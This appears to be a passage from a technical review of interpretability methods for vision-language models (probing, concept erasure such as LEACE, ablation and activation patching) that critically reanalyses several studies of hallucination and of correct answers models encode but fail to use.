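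A baseline naive Bayes classifier, trained on the text of the replies, adds up the evidence from single words and word pairs. Its accuracy on all labelled replies from two VLMs and three benchmarks was between 67.5% and 81.5%. Linear probes on the hidden states scored between 57.1% and 73.1%, and were less accurate than the text classifier in all eight comparisons. The probes' accuracy is therefore no evidence that the hidden states reveal more about mirages than the wording of the replies does.

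Ben-Levi and colleagues expected problems of this kind and built a second dataset to reduce them. They had another language model reword each question four times, and kept the questions where some versions led to a mirage and others did not. From each of these questions they took one version of each kind, so the picture and the meaning of the question were the same in both. Probes trained on these pairs beat the text classifier by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points.

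They conclude with high confidence that the probes detect more than surface features. The smaller margins do not support that much confidence, and the linear probes did not always beat the text classifier. On one medical benchmark, a probe on the MLP outputs of the smaller model, Ovis2.5 2B, scored 63.3% and the text classifier scored 66.7%, though the training set contained only 18 examples. The text classifier, a naive Bayes model, also ignores word order beyond neighbouring pairs, so a stronger one might come closer to the probes' accuracy.

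The paper's best scores, up to 98.3%, come from probes on the difference between the states with and without the picture. The label's definition may explain much of this. A reply counts as a non-mirage when the model refuses to answer without the picture, and the states from the run without the picture may reflect that refusal.

Ben-Levi and colleagues ran the text classifier on the replies because their probes used states from the replies. Most probes for hidden answers use states from before the reply, so the matching baseline is a text classifier given the question and its options. If a probe also uses states from words the model has already written, the classifier has to be given those words too.

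### Why telling real from blank images is not enough

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open VLMs 1,000 questions each, first with the original picture and then with a black image, random noise or an unrelated picture in its place. They trained linear probes on the state at the last text position to tell real pictures from black ones. In every model, the probe at the best layer was at least 99% accurate, and in eight of the nine, the probes at all layers were more than 99.6% accurate.

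This does not show that the states contain the answers. The probe's label is "real" for every original picture, whatever the picture shows and whatever the question is, so the label carries no information about which answer is right for which picture. A probe could separate nearly all photographs from black images even if the states held only the pictures' average brightness, which does not reveal how many legs an ostrich has. Hong and Quan likewise conclude only that the states carry a signal that the image is missing, not that they encode the answer or that the model uses the signal.

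The ninth model, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, had an accuracy of 19% at the first layer. Hong and Quan call this chance, but guessing would give 50%. The model's design probably explains the result. Image information enters its language model through separate attention layers, so before the first of these, the state at a text position is the same with a real picture as with a black one. The probe's data then contain each state twice, once labelled "real" and once "black". With five random folds, about four in five test examples have their other copy in the training set, with the opposite label. A probe that had perfectly memorised its training examples would get all of these wrong and about half of the rest right, for an accuracy of about 10%. If this happened, the 19% is a sign that a linear probe memorised individual questions. Keeping both versions of a question in the same fold would have brought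 the accuracy close to 50%.

The paper mainly studies what the models do with a black image. They made up an answer in 1.1% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the model, although the probes detected the missing picture almost perfectly in every model. Hong and Quan count a case as "visual sycophancy" if the black image makes statements such as "The image is completely black" much more likely and clearly changes the model's output probabilities, but the model still makes up an answer. This applied to 28.1% of the 9,000 cases. In another 47.8%, the output probabilities also changed, but the model refused to answer or pointed out that the image was blank.

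An earlier version of the paper counted a case as sycophancy if the model's own reply was more probable than a fixed refusal. A model's own reply is nearly always more probable than a sentence someone else has written, so the test was almost certain to count each case as sycophancy. It did so in 6,827 of 6,828 cases, including those where the reply was itself a refusal. Hong and Quan now check whether the model answered.

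### Simple visual cues

Ben-Ami and colleagues ran the widest set of controls among these studies. They used timestamps in the datasets to label whether the frames contained the evidence for the question. They also measured how well three other signals predicted the label: elapsed time, the model's confidence in its answer, and the image vectors before the language model's first layer. The table gives the AUC in four of their nine evaluations, most of them with Qwen3-VL 8B.

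| Evaluation | Shuffled labels | Confidence | Image vectors before the first layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking videos with recoloured objects | 0.524 | 0.845 | 0.500 | 0.985 |
| NExT-GQA, two questions and two clips from each video | 0.498 | 0.588 | 0.500 | 0.727 |
| ST-Evidence-Gen, clips of increasing length | 0.578 | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.827 |
| Oops!, short clips | 0.496 | 0.642 | 0.654 | 0.874 |

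Before its first layer, the language model has not yet combined the image vectors with the question. In the last two evaluations, these vectors predicted the label fairly well, so the clips with and without the evidence must have differed in ways unrelated to the question. Comparing the probe only with chance would have counted the effect of these differences as part of the probe's success. The last prompt token's state before the first layer cannot serve as a baseline because it is the same for every clip with the same question, so its AUC is always 0.5.

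Elapsed time was a strong cue in some designs. When Ben-Ami and colleagues drew all the clips without evidence from before the evidence appeared, time alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.950, but the AUC fell to 0.527 when they drew those clips from both before and after. On the clips of increasing length in ST-Evidence-Gen, time alone still gave an AUC of 0.722, which reduces the probe's lead over the best simple baseline from 0.176 to 0.105.

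The most convincing control used two questions about the same video, with the evidence for each appearing at a different time. Ben-Ami and colleagues cut one clip for each question, containing only the evidence for that question, and paired each clip with both questions. Each clip and each question therefore appears in one pair with enough evidence and one without, so a classifier that sees only the clips or only the questions can do no better than chance.

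On 1,208 such sets, the probe had an AUC of 0.727. When the question changed and the frames stayed the same, the probe's score moved in the right direction 66.1% of the time in natural footage, compared with 98.1% in the cooking videos with recoloured objects. The signal therefore depends on the combination of question and video, but it is weak in natural footage.

On questions the model answered wrongly, the probe still predicted whether the evidence was present, with an AUC of 0.722. This somewhat supports the idea that VLMs register evidence they fail to use. However, the label indicates only whether the frames contain the evidence, so a probe could predict it perfectly from a state that does not contain the answer.

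### One question, two pictures

For a probe of the answer itself, the matching design asks the same question about two pictures that differ in only one fact. For example, an arrow points from A to B in one diagram and from B to A in the other. Sion (2026) proves a general result about such pairs in *Before the Choice*, a study of text-only models. A classifier that receives only information shared by both cases must give the same answer to both. The right answers differ, so it is right at most once per pair. Its accuracy over all pairs therefore cannot exceed 50%, and guessing at random does not raise this limit.

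In a VLM study, this limit covers the question, the options, the prompt and the language prior. The researcher does not have to train a question-only probe to measure how well the text alone predicts the answer, or worry that a better text classifier would have predicted it more accurately.

The proof does not cover anything that changes together with the fact. For example, editing a photograph to give an ostrich a third leg may leave traces, and a probe trained on pairs of original and edited photographs could learn to associate those traces with unusual answers. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by training their counting probes only on unedited photographs. Theodoridis and colleagues generated both versions of each traffic scene in a simulator, so neither was an edited copy of the other.

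A useless probe can be right about both pictures in a pair more often than the 25% expected from independent guesses. If it always gives opposite answers to the two pictures, without knowing which is which, it gets both right half the time. Sion found this problem in simulations and dropped a planned threshold of 25%. He instead compared accuracy on single cases with 50%, and treated related cases as one unit in the significance test. On this test, his probe for the path that a language model had not chosen in a simple maze-like task was right 52.1% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.18).

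Pairs of pictures with opposite correct answers to the same yes/no question are particularly useful for studying errors. If a VLM gives the same answer for both pictures, one answer must be wrong, and neither the question nor the model's answer distinguishes the pictures. If the probe's score for "yes" is higher for the picture where "yes" is correct in 85% of such pairs, its information must come from the pictures and not from copying or reversing the model's answer.

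The researcher can then compare the pictures in each of the same pairs by the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If this difference is also higher for the right picture in most pairs, the visual evidence reaches the output but other influences outweigh it. If it is higher in only about half of them, while the probe still gets 85% right, the evidence can be decoded from the probed state but has no consistent effect on the choice between the two answers.

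## Removing the decoded information

If a probe can tell apart two pictures with different answers, the hidden state varies with the answer. Researchers can delete the part that varies, a method called ablation, to test whether the model needs it. If the output hardly changes, the model did not need the information at that layer and position, though it may have used a copy elsewhere. If the output gets worse, the model needed something that the deletion removed, but researchers still have to show that this was the decoded answer.

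### Projecting out what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. They removed the information with iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the probe reads. For a yes/no probe with direction w, replace each state h with h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w, which makes w · h zero.
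3. Train a new probe on the changed states. If it finds other directions that predict the property, remove those too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no more than one percentage point better than always giving the most common label.

Deleting almost any part of a state can do some harm, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

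| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
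| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT clearly relied on it. BERT did not rely on phrase boundaries at this layer, although a probe could decode them well. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them. The result also depends on the task. When BERT predicted hidden words, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

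The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional states was almost as harmful as removing the chosen ones. The group also gave the removed property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for the other five properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

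Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence because it comes from six properties whose baselines range from 11% to 86%. Using each probe's improvement over its baseline instead of its raw accuracy gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word prediction, but six properties are too few to establish that correlation either. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a decodable property can be unnecessary.

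Linear removal also leaves nonlinear traces of the property, which later layers can use to recover it. When the group removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. A small effect on the output can therefore mean that the model restored the information before using it.

### Erasing a property in one step

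Nullspace projection needs many rounds because removing one probe's direction usually leaves some difference between the average states for "yes" and "no". The next probe can use this difference. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant prediction, as measured by log loss and similar losses, exactly when the average state is the same for every label. The method it introduces, least-squares concept erasure, makes these averages equal while changing the states as little as possible:

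r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all states. The matrix W rescales the states to have equal variance in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the label after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no label, let δ be the average "yes" state minus the average "no" state, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the states. If Σ is invertible, the formula becomes

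r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction measures how far h lies towards "yes", on a scale where the two averages are one unit apart. The formula then moves h back by that multiple of δ, so both averages end up at μ.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the "yes" and "no" states have equal averages. Suppose the value along one direction is 0 in every "yes" state, while in "no" states it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but the "no" state has the higher value in 90% of yes/no pairs. Researchers should therefore train a new probe after the erasure and check its AUC as well as its log loss.

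*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly decodable, while the paper's own method removed 17 dimensions. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, whereas the paper's method did the most at layer 11 and had only mild effects before layer 8. Much of the damage from nullspace projection at layer 6 may therefore have come from removing hundreds of other dimensions.

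A second experiment removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. It fitted each layer's eraser to the states produced after erasure in earlier layers. For LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24. Both erasers prevented linear classifiers from detecting parts of speech, so much of the cruder one's effect came from damage to other information.

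For a yes/no answer in a VLM, the edit removes a single direction. Removing one random direction out of 2,560 is a weak control, because a random direction usually carries very little information. A better control is to erase a different decodable property, such as a node's colour when the question is about which way an arrow points.

### Features that go with the answer

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that a probe's direction can include features that are only correlated with the property it predicts. They prove that this can happen even when the property's own features already allow 100% accuracy. This happens because training tends to produce a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, and a correlated feature can widen the margin for the examples closest to the boundary.

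In the earlier example of a state with two numbers, a was the true answer and b the language prior. Suppose that the model ignores a and answers by the sign of b. In the probe's training data b usually agrees with a, so the probe learns the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). For the state (1, 0.5), projecting out this direction gives

(1, 0.5) − 1.1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.12, −0.16)

The language prior has changed sign, so the model's answer changes from "yes" to "no". A researcher would conclude that the model used the true answer, although it used only the prior. Removing a random direction would not expose the mistake, because few random directions affect b as much.

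Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on four datasets. The more strongly the property correlated with the model's main task, the more task information nullspace projection removed, until the classifier was only guessing. When they started from a classifier that did not use the property, the projection either made it use the property or lowered its accuracy. They list amnesic probing among the affected methods, since it treats a fall in accuracy as evidence that the model used the property.

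Least-squares erasure does not solve this problem. If b is higher on average when the true answer is "yes", then δ has a component along b, so the erasure also changes b. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the eraser on pictures in which the true answer is independent of the language prior, for instance by including equally many pictures with each answer to the same question.

### Deleting parts of a diagram

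Yoshida and colleagues made a detailed attempt to test decoded information in VLMs by removing it. Their study covers 11 properties of diagrams. Four describe a node (its colour, its shape, the number of edges into it and the number out of it) and four describe an edge (its colour, style, existence and direction). The other three are whether a path leads from A to B through another node, how many nodes are labelled A, and how many edges the diagram has.

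In pilot experiments, probes reached 100% accuracy on some image patches by using a shortcut. A probe for the colour of node A could output the colour in its patch without identifying the node there as A. This worked because node A was in the same place in every test diagram in a set. Yoshida and colleagues therefore added an equal number of training diagrams without the node or edge in question and labelled them "target absent". A probe that outputs any colour in its patch misclassifies these diagrams, and adding them stopped the shortcut.

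For the removal test, at every patch position where the probe did better than chance, they replaced the hidden state with the average state over all diagrams and positions. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen positions. The table gives Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy after the targeted replacement minus its accuracy after the random one, in percentage points, for three layers of the language model.

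| Property | Chance | Accuracy before replacement | Layer 0 | Layer 18 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node shape | 20% | 78.4% | −52.0 | −10.4 | 0.0 |
| Edges into a node | 20% | 53.7% | −19.7 | −3.9 | 0.0 |
| Edge colour | 12.5% | 80.6% | −28.8 | −30.7 | 0.0 |
| Edge existence | 50% | 81.2% | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Edge direction | 50% | 53.9% | −0.5 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Path through another node | 50% | 55.9% | −0.3 | −1.8 | +0.1 |
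| Number of edges (separate test) | 20% | 83.8% | −21.2 | −20.9 | +0.1 |

The model needed the selected positions to name a node's shape or an edge's colour. Replacing states in the last layers of the vision encoder also had large effects, lowering accuracy on node shape by 55.7 points. The other three VLMs that Yoshida and colleagues tested also lost accuracy on node colour, node shape and edge colour.

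However, the replacement deletes everything at a position, including the node's letter. If the model can no longer find node A, it cannot name A's shape, even if it never used the direction that the probe read. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs these positions, but not that it needs the decoded information specifically. Erasing only the property's directions at the same positions would test this more directly.

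At layer 35, replacing the states changed the result for each property by at most 0.2 points. The probes' accuracy on image positions had changed little from layer to layer, so the properties were still decodable at that layer. This is good evidence that decodable information goes unused at a particular place, and it comes largely from questions the model usually answers correctly. In earlier layers, the model had presumably copied what it needed to other positions.

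The main experiment could not test the number of edges, because in most layers the probe did better than chance at every position. The targeted and random replacements therefore changed the same states, and the difference between them was necessarily zero. Yoshida and colleagues repeated the test using only the half of the positions where the probe did best, and the last row shows the results. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree for any property with many selected positions. If the probe does better than chance at 80% of the positions, a random choice of the same size includes about 80% of the selected ones, so the comparison underestimates their importance.

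### Where accuracy cannot fall

The claimed gap between what the model represents and what it answers is based on edge direction and paths, two properties on which the model was close to guessing. Removing all information about direction should lower accuracy from 53.9% to 50%, a loss of only 3.9 points, and the possible loss for paths is 5.9 points. This is a floor effect, meaning that accuracy is already too low for an intervention to reduce it much. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that their test reveals little about these two properties, so their causal evidence mainly covers the ones without a large gap.

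On flowcharts, the model scored exactly 50.0% on both properties, and removing the direction had almost no effect. A model that always gives the same answer would get this score. If its bias toward that answer is strong enough, accuracy stays at 50% whether the model does not use the direction at all or gives it too little weight.

The removal test is also limited because it replaced only image patches. In the synthetic diagrams, probes on individual patches found little information about direction. The clearest signal was at text positions, and the test did not replace the states there.

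For the existence of an edge, the model was right 81.2% of the time, far above the floor, yet the replacement in the language model lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Yoshida and colleagues group this result with the near-chance properties, which fits some of the other VLMs but not Qwen3-VL 8B. Few patches had passed the threshold for properties of edges, so the model may have relied on positions that the probe missed. The scoring may also be a problem, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the right label, and "not exist" contains "exist". If this rule were applied literally, a model that always answered "not exist" would score 100%.

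Fine-tuning gives some indirect evidence about the direction of edges. Training only the language model on 4,900 diagrams raised accuracy from 53.9% to 70.8%, while the probes' accuracy stayed largely the same. The vision encoder was frozen, so its output must already have contained information about direction that the language model could learn to use. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that training made this information usable. It may not have been usable before because training texts rarely describe arrows. They found only 646 descriptions of an arrow's direction among the 665,298 examples in LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. As with the fine-tuning by Fu and colleagues, though, the improvement does not show how much the original model used the information.

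### Measuring scores on error trials

On error trials, accuracy is already at its floor, so removing evidence for the right answer cannot lower it. The output scores can still change, as in the two-number example, where flipping *a* changed the scores but not the wrong answer.

The problem also occurs outside VLMs. Truong studied how small networks respond to changes in training, and measured test loss instead of accuracy because most of the networks were almost always right or almost always wrong. The difference in accuracy would have been zero for most of them even if the change in training had an effect.

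For the direction of an edge, researchers could combine erasure with matched pairs of diagrams. Let s be the model's score for "forward" minus its score for "backward", and measure

D = s(forward diagram) − s(backward diagram)

Suppose s is 2.4 for the forward diagram and 2.0 for the backward one. The model answers "forward" both times and is right half the time, but D is 0.4, so the direction does affect its scores. If erasing the direction from a hidden state changes both scores to 2.2, D falls to zero while accuracy stays at 50%. In that case, the model used the information in that state, but its constant preference for "forward" was too strong for the information to change the answer. If D stays at 0.4, the direction affected the output by another route. If D was close to zero before the erasure, the direction had no average effect to remove.

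Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, measured how removing information changed the probability of the right answer, separately for questions the model got right and those it got wrong. They tested Qwen2.5-VL 3B on 3,500 questions about photographs from GQA, a dataset that breaks each question into steps and marks the objects involved. There were 500 questions for each of seven operations, such as selecting an object, following a spatial relation or naming an attribute. For each question, they replaced the states at the relevant object's patches with the average over all patches in the picture, one layer at a time, and recorded the largest drop in the log-probability of the right answer across the 36 layers.

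On questions about relations, such as "Where is the girl?", the model was right 44.8% of the time. The log-probability of the right answer dropped by an average of 0.894 when the model had answered correctly and 1.116 when it had not. A drop of 1.116 cuts the probability to about a third, so the object's states favoured the right answer even on errors. They did not favour it enough for the model to give it, as expected if other evidence outweighed them. When the task was to select an object, by contrast, the drop was 0.975 on correct answers and 0.489 on errors, so the evidence may have been weaker when the model failed.

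These figures don't isolate the effect of removing a decoded answer, because the replacement deletes all information about the object. The largest of 36 drops is also biased upwards, like the accuracy of the best of many probes. But on questions that required filtering objects by an attribute, the drop was only about 0.22 for both right and wrong answers, so this bias probably doesn't explain all of the effect on relations.

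Removing the object made the right answer less likely, so its presence had helped. This contradicts Gupta and colleagues, who interpret the larger drop on relation errors as "over-grounding" and conclude that access to the correct visual information harms the model's performance. The drop was also only slightly larger on errors than on correct answers (0.17 standard deviations), and the choice of measure may have produced that difference. For example, with two possible answers, lowering the right one's lead from 3 logits to 2 reduces its log-probability by 0.08, while lowering it from −1 to −2 reduces it by 0.81. The same loss of evidence thus looks ten times larger on an error trial, which is a reason to compare the scores of the competing answers directly.

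Gupta and colleagues also traced the route of the information by stopping the last position from attending to the object's patches, one layer at a time. On relation questions, the largest drop was 0.164 for correct answers and 0.298 for errors, and the difference was concentrated in layers 28 to 35. Direct attention in any one layer thus accounted for much less than the object's states as a whole. This intervention doesn't block information about the object that reaches the last position through the words of the question or through several layers. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, no intervention showed a significant difference between right and wrong answers for relations or for selecting objects. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the patches of different objects are harder to tell apart in LLaVA's states, so replacing one object's patches removes less information specific to it.

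## Swapping hidden states between two inputs

Removing information from a hidden state can show that a model depended on it. Activation patching replaces the state with one from a run on another input, so researchers can also predict which answer the model should move towards. If a state carries the direction of an arrow and the model uses that information, inserting the state from a "forward" diagram into a run on a "backward" diagram should raise the score for "forward". If the score doesn't change, the model may not use the state, or the experiment may have been unable to produce the change.

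### The procedure

The donor is the input that supplies the state, and the receiver is the input whose run is altered. The following steps are adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*:

1. Choose a donor and a receiver that differ in one fact, such as two diagrams with the same question and opposite arrows.
2. Choose the layer and the position or positions to replace.
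3. Write down how the output should change if the model uses the information there.
4. Run the model on the donor and store the state.
5. Run the model on the receiver, overwrite the state at the same layer and position with the stored one, and let the later layers continue from there.
6. Compare the output with the ordinary runs on both inputs, and repeat for other pairs, layers and positions.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a text-only model. The donor is "The Louvre is in" and the receiver is "The Colosseum is in", so a successful swap raises the score for "Paris" relative to "Rome". The swap tests only information that differs between the two inputs. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the result doesn't show where the model represents either of those features. If the donor were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same swap would test where the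 model represents the language of the prompt.

In a model that works from left to right, swapping hidden states at positions before the first difference between two inputs has no effect, because those states are identical in both runs. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a patching study of VLMs, therefore leaves those positions out.

To study errors, researchers usually take a donor that the model answers correctly and a receiver that it gets wrong. If the swap restores the right answer, the inserted state was sufficient. Swapping from a wrong run into a right one tests whether the original state was necessary. The two tests can disagree. If an answer needs two components together, restoring one has no effect, but damaging either one does. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one works, but damaging one has no effect because the other still provides the answer.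 Language models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed.

### Scores as well as flipped answers

The simplest measure of a swap is how often the answer flips. A finer one uses the margin m, the score for the donor's answer minus the score for the receiver's. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, report flips together with a restoration score:

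R = (m after the swap − m of the receiver) / (m of the donor − m of the receiver)

R is 0 if the swap has no effect and 1 if it reproduces the donor's margin. Suppose m is −3 for the receiver and +2 for the donor, and the swap raises the receiver's margin to −1. Then R is 2/5 = 0.4, although the answer stays the same.

Counting only flipped answers would have hidden most of the effect in Zhou and colleagues' leg-counting experiment. In 131 of the 138 cases where their 3B model counted the normal picture correctly, it gave the same answer for the edited one, so even swapping in the final state could have flipped only 7 answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise counts a 50% fall in the margin as significant even if almost no answers flip.

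Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a swap that merely damages the computation tends to make the two answers' scores more equal. On an error trial, the wrong answer starts out ahead, so such damage looks like evidence for the right one. Researchers can check for this by reporting the two scores separately and inserting states from unrelated donors. Results also depend on which score is used. In a test on GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that one word of the prompt looked much more important when measured by the answer's probability than by the difference between two scores.

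### A network that counts squares

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with linear probes in a vision transformer, the type of network many VLMs use as their vision encoder. They trained it to count one to ten black shapes, each a square that fills one image patch or a rectangle that fills three. The network has 12 layers and one vector, or token, for each patch. An additional CLS token collects information from the whole image, and the network computes its answer from that token. After training, the network counted correctly in every training and test image.

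Huang and Chang's main example is a pair of images. One contains a square (A) and a rectangle (B), and the other contains only A. They swapped tokens between the model's runs on the two images, in both directions, one layer at a time.

| Tokens swapped | Layers where the count changed to the donor's | Accuracy of linear probes for the count |
|---|---|---|
| B, or the empty patches in its place | Early | Low in early layers |
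| A | Middle | Rises through the middle layers, above 90% only in the final ones |
| CLS | Final | Above 90% from the middle layers on |

The effect of swapping B is unsurprising, since it adds or removes an object before the network has finished counting. The swaps of A are more interesting because A is in the same place in both images. In the middle layers, inserting A's token from the two-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. Swapping A's token would have changed nothing if it encoded only the square at that position, so it must also contain information about the rest of the image, even though probes on object tokens in these layers predicted the count poorly.

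In the final layers, probes on the object tokens were more than 90% accurate, but swapping these tokens no longer changed the answer. The architecture guarantees this for the last layer's outputs, just as it does for those at a VLM's image positions. In the layers just before it, attention could still have carried the count to the CLS token, so the lack of an effect there is a real finding. In the middle layers, probes could also read the count from the CLS token, but swapping it did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that later attention steps keep adding information from the object tokens to the CLS token, overriding the swap. They describe this explanation as preliminary.

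With more objects, the swaps moved the answer towards the donor's count without always reaching it. In one test, the donor contained a rectangle and three squares, and the receiver contained only the rectangle. Inserting the rectangle's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0), but the effect disappeared in layers 9 to 11. Inserting the tokens for the rectangle and one square raised it to 3 in layers 6 and 7. Inserting the tokens for the rectangle and two squares never produced 4. The middle-layer tokens influence the count but do not seem to specify it exactly, which fits the low probe accuracy.

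The probes also had a harder task than the main swaps, because they had to distinguish ten counts while the swaps only had to move the answer between 1 and 2. A probe could separate those two counts well from a token's state and still do poorly over all ten. The probes also had only about 750 training images for states with 768 dimensions. The middle-layer result is good evidence that a weakly decodable state can affect the answer, but a probe trained only to tell one object from two might have done much better.

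The study covers only a 12-layer classifier without a language model, tested on synthetic images in which every shape is aligned to the patch grid. Huang and Chang tested 20 image pairs and report that the pattern was general, but they give no average effects. Because the network made no errors, the study cannot show whether a correct count goes unused when a model answers wrongly.

### Right answers in POPE errors

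Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, looked for correct answers that three VLMs (LLaVA-1.5 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B) encoded but didn't use when they made errors. The main test was POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Zhang used its adversarial part, which asks about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, and analysed 200 errors per model.

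Zhang read the middle layers by applying the logit lens to the last position of the prompt. The right answer counted as encoded if it was the top-ranked word in at least one layer of a chosen range. By this measure, it was encoded in 74.5% of LLaVA's errors, 91.0% of Qwen's and 68.5% of InternVL3's. Swapping hidden states then changed almost no answers. The best combination of layer and position corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and one of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the models encode the right answer in their middle layers and that they don't use it, but neither claim is secure.

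In 148 of LLaVA's 200 errors, the object was in the picture and the model answered "no". A readout that always gives "yes" would therefore be right on 74% of the errors, and the logit lens was right on 74.5%, a difference of one error. Zhang reports that the lens found the right answer for 95% to 100% of the wrong "no" answers and for less than 5% of the wrong "yes" answers, close to the 100% and 0% that a constant "yes" would produce. To rule out that the lens simply favors "yes", one would have to know how often it also ranks "yes" first when the object is absent and LLaVA correctly answers "no".

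A second experiment with LLaVA fits the same explanation. Zhang added the lens scores from layer 12 to the model's final scores. This corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers for which the lens had decoded "yes", six of the seven for which it had not, and none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. A constant push towards "yes" would have the same effect. It would also turn correct "no" answers into errors, and Zhang notes that applying such a correction to the whole benchmark does not raise accuracy.

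Always answering "yes" would be right on 79% of Qwen's errors, well below the reported 91.0%. But the right answer needs to rank first in only one of 12 layers, and on a yes/no question it is whichever answer the model did not give. A lens whose top answer switches between "yes" and "no" from layer to layer would therefore score close to 100%. This is even easier for InternVL3, where the range covers 21 of 28 layers. The results lack a comparison with how often the wrong answer ranks first in some layer when the model is right.

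The encoded rates also conflict with one of the paper's tables. Zhang sorts errors by whether they follow the model's default answer, which is "yes" for LLaVA and "no" for the other two. Errors against the default count as perception failures if the lens did not find the right answer. One table lists 24 perception failures for Qwen and 100 for InternVL3. At most 88% of Qwen's errors and 50% of InternVL3's can then have an encoded answer, but the paper reports 91.0% and 68.5%. Another table lists 18 and 55 perception failures, which fits the reported rates. The first table may have the numbers for two of Qwen's categories swapped. Zhang attributes slight differences to the choice of layers, but the difference between 100 and 55 is not slight. Classing LLaVA as a model that tends to say "yes" is also odd, since three quarters of its errors are a wrong "no".

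### Donors that carry the wrong answer

The patching result has a more basic problem. Zhang used only donors that the model answered correctly and whose right answer differed from the receiver's. On a yes/no question, the donor's state therefore leads to the same wrong answer that the model already gives for the receiver.

Suppose a picture contains a chair, but LLaVA answers "no" when asked whether it does. The right answer is "yes", so the donor must be a question that LLaVA correctly answers with "no". If the inserted state completely determines the output, LLaVA will answer "no" again. Zhang counts the swap as a success only if LLaVA now answers "yes".

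| Receiver's right answer | Model's answer before the swap | Donor | Answer after the swap if the state decides it | Answer counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Opposite right answer, model says "no" | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Opposite right answer, model says "yes" | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Same right answer, model says "yes" | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Same right answer, model says "no" | No | No |

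Zhang used only the pairings in the first two rows. In those pairings, swapping a state that the model uses should not flip its answer to the right one. For example, swapping the last layer's output at the last position reproduces the donor's answer, so the success rate there would be 0% under Zhang's rule, although the model certainly uses that state.

Zhang excluded donors with the same right answer because they could impose their own answer on the receiver. This concern is partly justified, since a flip caused by such a donor shows only that the model can read an answer from that layer and position, not that the receiver's own decoded answer had any influence. But a state that later layers use to choose an answer should impose its answer when swapped in. With more than two possible answers, researchers can keep donors with a different right answer and count how often the output changes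 to the donor's answer.

On POPE, a researcher could test whether the state at a given layer and position can determine the output by using donors with the same correct answer, with opposite-answer donors as the control. For 50 pictures in which the model overlooks an object, the researcher could insert states from questions to which the model correctly answers "yes", and then from questions to which it correctly answers "no". If the "yes" states correct 30 answers and the "no" states correct one, later layers read the answer from that state. If each set corrects 15, the swap probably just disrupts the model. If neither changes the answers or the scores, the state had no measurable effect at that point. Dai and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their card-selection task, while Zhang's experiment includes only the opposite-answer control.

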